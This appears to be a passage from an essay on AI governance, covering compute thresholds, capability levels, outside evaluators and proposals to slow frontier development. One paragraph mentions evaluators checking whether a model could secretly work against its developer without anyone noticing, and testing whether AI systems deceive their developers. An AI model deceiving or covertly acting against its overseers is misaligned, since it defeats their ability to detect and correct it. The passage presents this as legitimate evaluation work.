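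Scientific research can also be fairly easy to control, because governments fund much of it. In the 1970s, biologists paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, assessed the danger, and resumed with stricter laboratory rules. No disaster followed. Parson counts this as a possible success, but admits that it may just have been luck.

Technologies have been much harder to control when they cause harm in a way nobody knew about, as the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer did, or when the harm depends on how people choose to use them. Control is also hard when one name covers many different things, as Parson says "AI" does. A rule for "AI" can easily cover harmless programs and miss dangerous ones.

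For such cases, he recommends taking speculative risks seriously, imposing some controls before the details are clear, and letting expert bodies tighten or loosen them later. Collingridge similarly advised choosing technologies and policies that people can still correct, because he thought trying to predict effects more accurately would not help enough.

This is the best argument for general preparation. Trained inspectors, test laboratories and a legal duty to report accidents would help against many dangers. But they may not fit the danger that arrives, and governments can easily cut the budget for something that hasn't happened yet. Parson also accepts that early controls will sometimes be too strict, and that they shift power from elected politicians to experts.

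### Thresholds and what they measure

Another approach is to build the kind of alarm Grace describes, with a rule that takes effect when some measure reaches an agreed level. If preparation takes P years and the technology doubles every D years, the alarm has to go off when the technology reaches this fraction of the dangerous level:

f = 2^(−P/D)

If preparation takes five years, f is 13% for a technology that doubles every 1.7 years and 3% for one that doubles every year. For one that doubles every four months, f is 0.003%, or about one part in 33,000, which few people would accept as a reason to act.

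Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model for dangerous abilities, and report serious incidents. Training compute is a convenient measure because developers know how much a training run will use before it starts, whereas they can test a model's abilities only once it exists.

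Critics object that compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, and that a fixed threshold soon goes out of date. Training compute for leading language models has doubled every 5.2 months, which amounts to nearly 50-fold growth between August 2024, when the act entered into force, and the end of 2026. A threshold that once covered only the largest models will therefore cover more and more ordinary ones.

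Better algorithms cause the opposite problem. They have made training about three times as efficient each year, so after two years a developer needs only about a ninth of the computing to reach the same ability. A model as capable as those the law was written for could therefore fall below the threshold. The threshold also doesn't account for improvements made after training, such as the changes in settings that tripled one OpenAI model's score on ARC-AGI-3. The Commission has to notice the problem before it can respond by changing the threshold or adding smaller models to the list.

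OpenAI bases its own rules on what a model can do. A model rated "High" needs strong safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" also needs them during development. In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity, as a precaution. On 7 August it said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and on 1 September it confirmed that it was. OpenAI had seven months between the two levels, and 25 days between its first public warning about Astra and the confirmation. A safeguard that takes a year to build would have been ready in time only if work on it had begun before the first model reached High.

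Measuring ability directly avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold, but OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in the results, writes the tests, decides which level a model has reached, and judges whether the safeguards are good enough.

Laws can bind companies that would prefer to ignore them, but they take longer. Illinois's governor signed an AI law in July 2026, and the audits it requires begin in 2028, at least 17 months later. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will grow about 20-fold in that time. Such a delay is reasonable because auditors need training and standards to apply, but it means the audits will check models very different from those the legislators had in mind.

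In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a whole day to greet another tree. He writes that AI models took only four years to go from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

### Who watches the indicators?

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a shared indicator for the whole industry. Under his plan, described in Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026), leading companies would measure perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next token in a text (lower is better). They would agree not to go below a certain score until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

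OpenAI published scores of 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for its latest models. (Ordinary perplexity can't fall below 1, so these figures must be on some other scale.) Like Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, this measure changes smoothly but can't show which ability will appear next. OpenAI linked scores below 0.8 to major gains in cybersecurity and mathematics only after the models existed. To choose a safe stopping point, companies would need to know what models could do at a score nobody has reached.

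Pachocki concedes that better reasoning methods can make a model more capable without changing its score. His proposal doesn't name a first threshold or bind any company. Companies would also have to trust each other's figures, which would probably require outside auditors.

OpenAI has begun to give outsiders access, and on 16 November it signed agreements with four groups, including METR and Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems deceive their developers. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that Apollo will have a team of six at the company for four months. The team will examine unreleased models and training data to see whether a model could secretly work against OpenAI and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

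Giving evaluators access to unreleased models could lengthen the warning for everyone else. thezvi welcomes the access agreements but argues that they fall short of the September pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as employees. A four-month pilot also covers only a short period at a company whose models change every few months.

### Slowing the approach

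If preparation can't go any faster, the alternative is to lengthen the warning by slowing the technology. A technology that doubles every four months would have to slow to doubling every nine months for it to take five years to get from 1% of a target to the target itself.

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools for such a slowdown, though they don't ask for a slowdown now. Their reason is that no company or country wants to slow down alone and nobody yet has a way to slow everyone at once. The tools would take time to build and would be useful only if they were ready before the danger, so this effort is a form of early preparation.

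On 30 November, Anthropic announced two steps of its own. It postponed the main phase of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. It will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days, and he calls the 14-day wait a first step that the company may extend.

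In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a wait of 14 days per generation of models hopelessly inadequate and thinks companies should stop altogether. He supposes that AI needs six more generations once it begins to improve itself. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add 84 days in total, while waiting 60 to 90 days for each would add 12 to 18 months.

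Waiting between models also adds too little warning in the example with a four-month doubling time. If each doubling required one new model, a 14-day wait would lengthen the warning from 2.2 years to 2.5, and a 90-day wait would lengthen it to 3.9, which is still too short for a response that takes five years. The real effect could be smaller, because researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait.

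Nobody outside Anthropic can check that it is keeping its promise. *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company is the only source for both the original training date and the new one, and that it decides for itself which research counts as safety work and so is exempt from the 14-day rule. Anthropic had told investors about the delay on 26 October, before its shares went on sale, so it was not new when Lotz (2026) reported it under the headline *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The delay is probably real, because a false statement to investors would carry legal risk.

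In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei justifies building AI by arguing that the risk depends on the choices of developers and governments, so careful developers can reduce it. The commentator thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's standards are still far too low, and that by racing to build advanced AI it pushes its competitors to race too.

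The most common objection to slowing down is competition between countries. If American companies slowed and Chinese ones didn't, the world might get no extra warning. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies couldn't learn from American models and methods. A US slowdown would therefore slow Chinese companies too. ChinaTalk expects limits on American computing or research to shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. This weakens the objection, although the estimate relies on Chinese companies continuing to follow American ones instead of developing their own methods.

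### The case against acting early

Acting early has drawbacks even when the danger is real. New technologies mostly bring benefits, and a delay postpones them. Amodei, who wants to slow AI down, expects it to help cure diseases and reduce poverty. If he is right, some people whom AI would have saved will die during any long delay.

Nuclear power shows how much harm too much precaution could do. The accident at Chernobyl killed about 35 people soon afterwards, and Parson cites estimates that its radiation will cause roughly 4,000 early deaths from cancer. He also cites an estimate that pollution from coal-fired power stations killed 13,200 people in the United States in 2010 alone. If fear of accidents kept coal plants running in place of reactors, the precaution probably killed more people than it saved. Parson uses the figures to argue that nuclear power has been well managed, but he accepts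 that such systems may contain too much precaution.

False alarms are another problem. Someone who acts whenever there is a 10% chance of disaster will be wrong nine times out of ten, even if every forecast is sound. That can still be the right policy if the loss is more than ten times the cost of acting. But the public sees nine expensive mistakes and may ignore the tenth warning. *Same Song, New Ticker* describes hearing AI companies call their own products dangerous since 2019 and no longer taking it seriously.

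Early action can also do damage. One signatory of *Pacing the Frontier* warns that a badly designed slowdown could make things worse. A rule written before anyone understands a technology may protect the companies that already sell it, or push development to places with less oversight.

The condition p × L > C can also be abused. If the possible loss is human extinction, L is so large that even a tiny p seems to justify any expense, and the same reasoning would apply to every other imaginable catastrophe. Anyone who uses the condition needs evidence that p isn't negligible and that the proposed action would help.

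These objections count much more against slowing a technology than against preparing for it. If a technology is delayed by a year, everyone loses a year of its benefits, whether or not the danger was real. An unnecessary test laboratory wastes only the money spent to build and run it.
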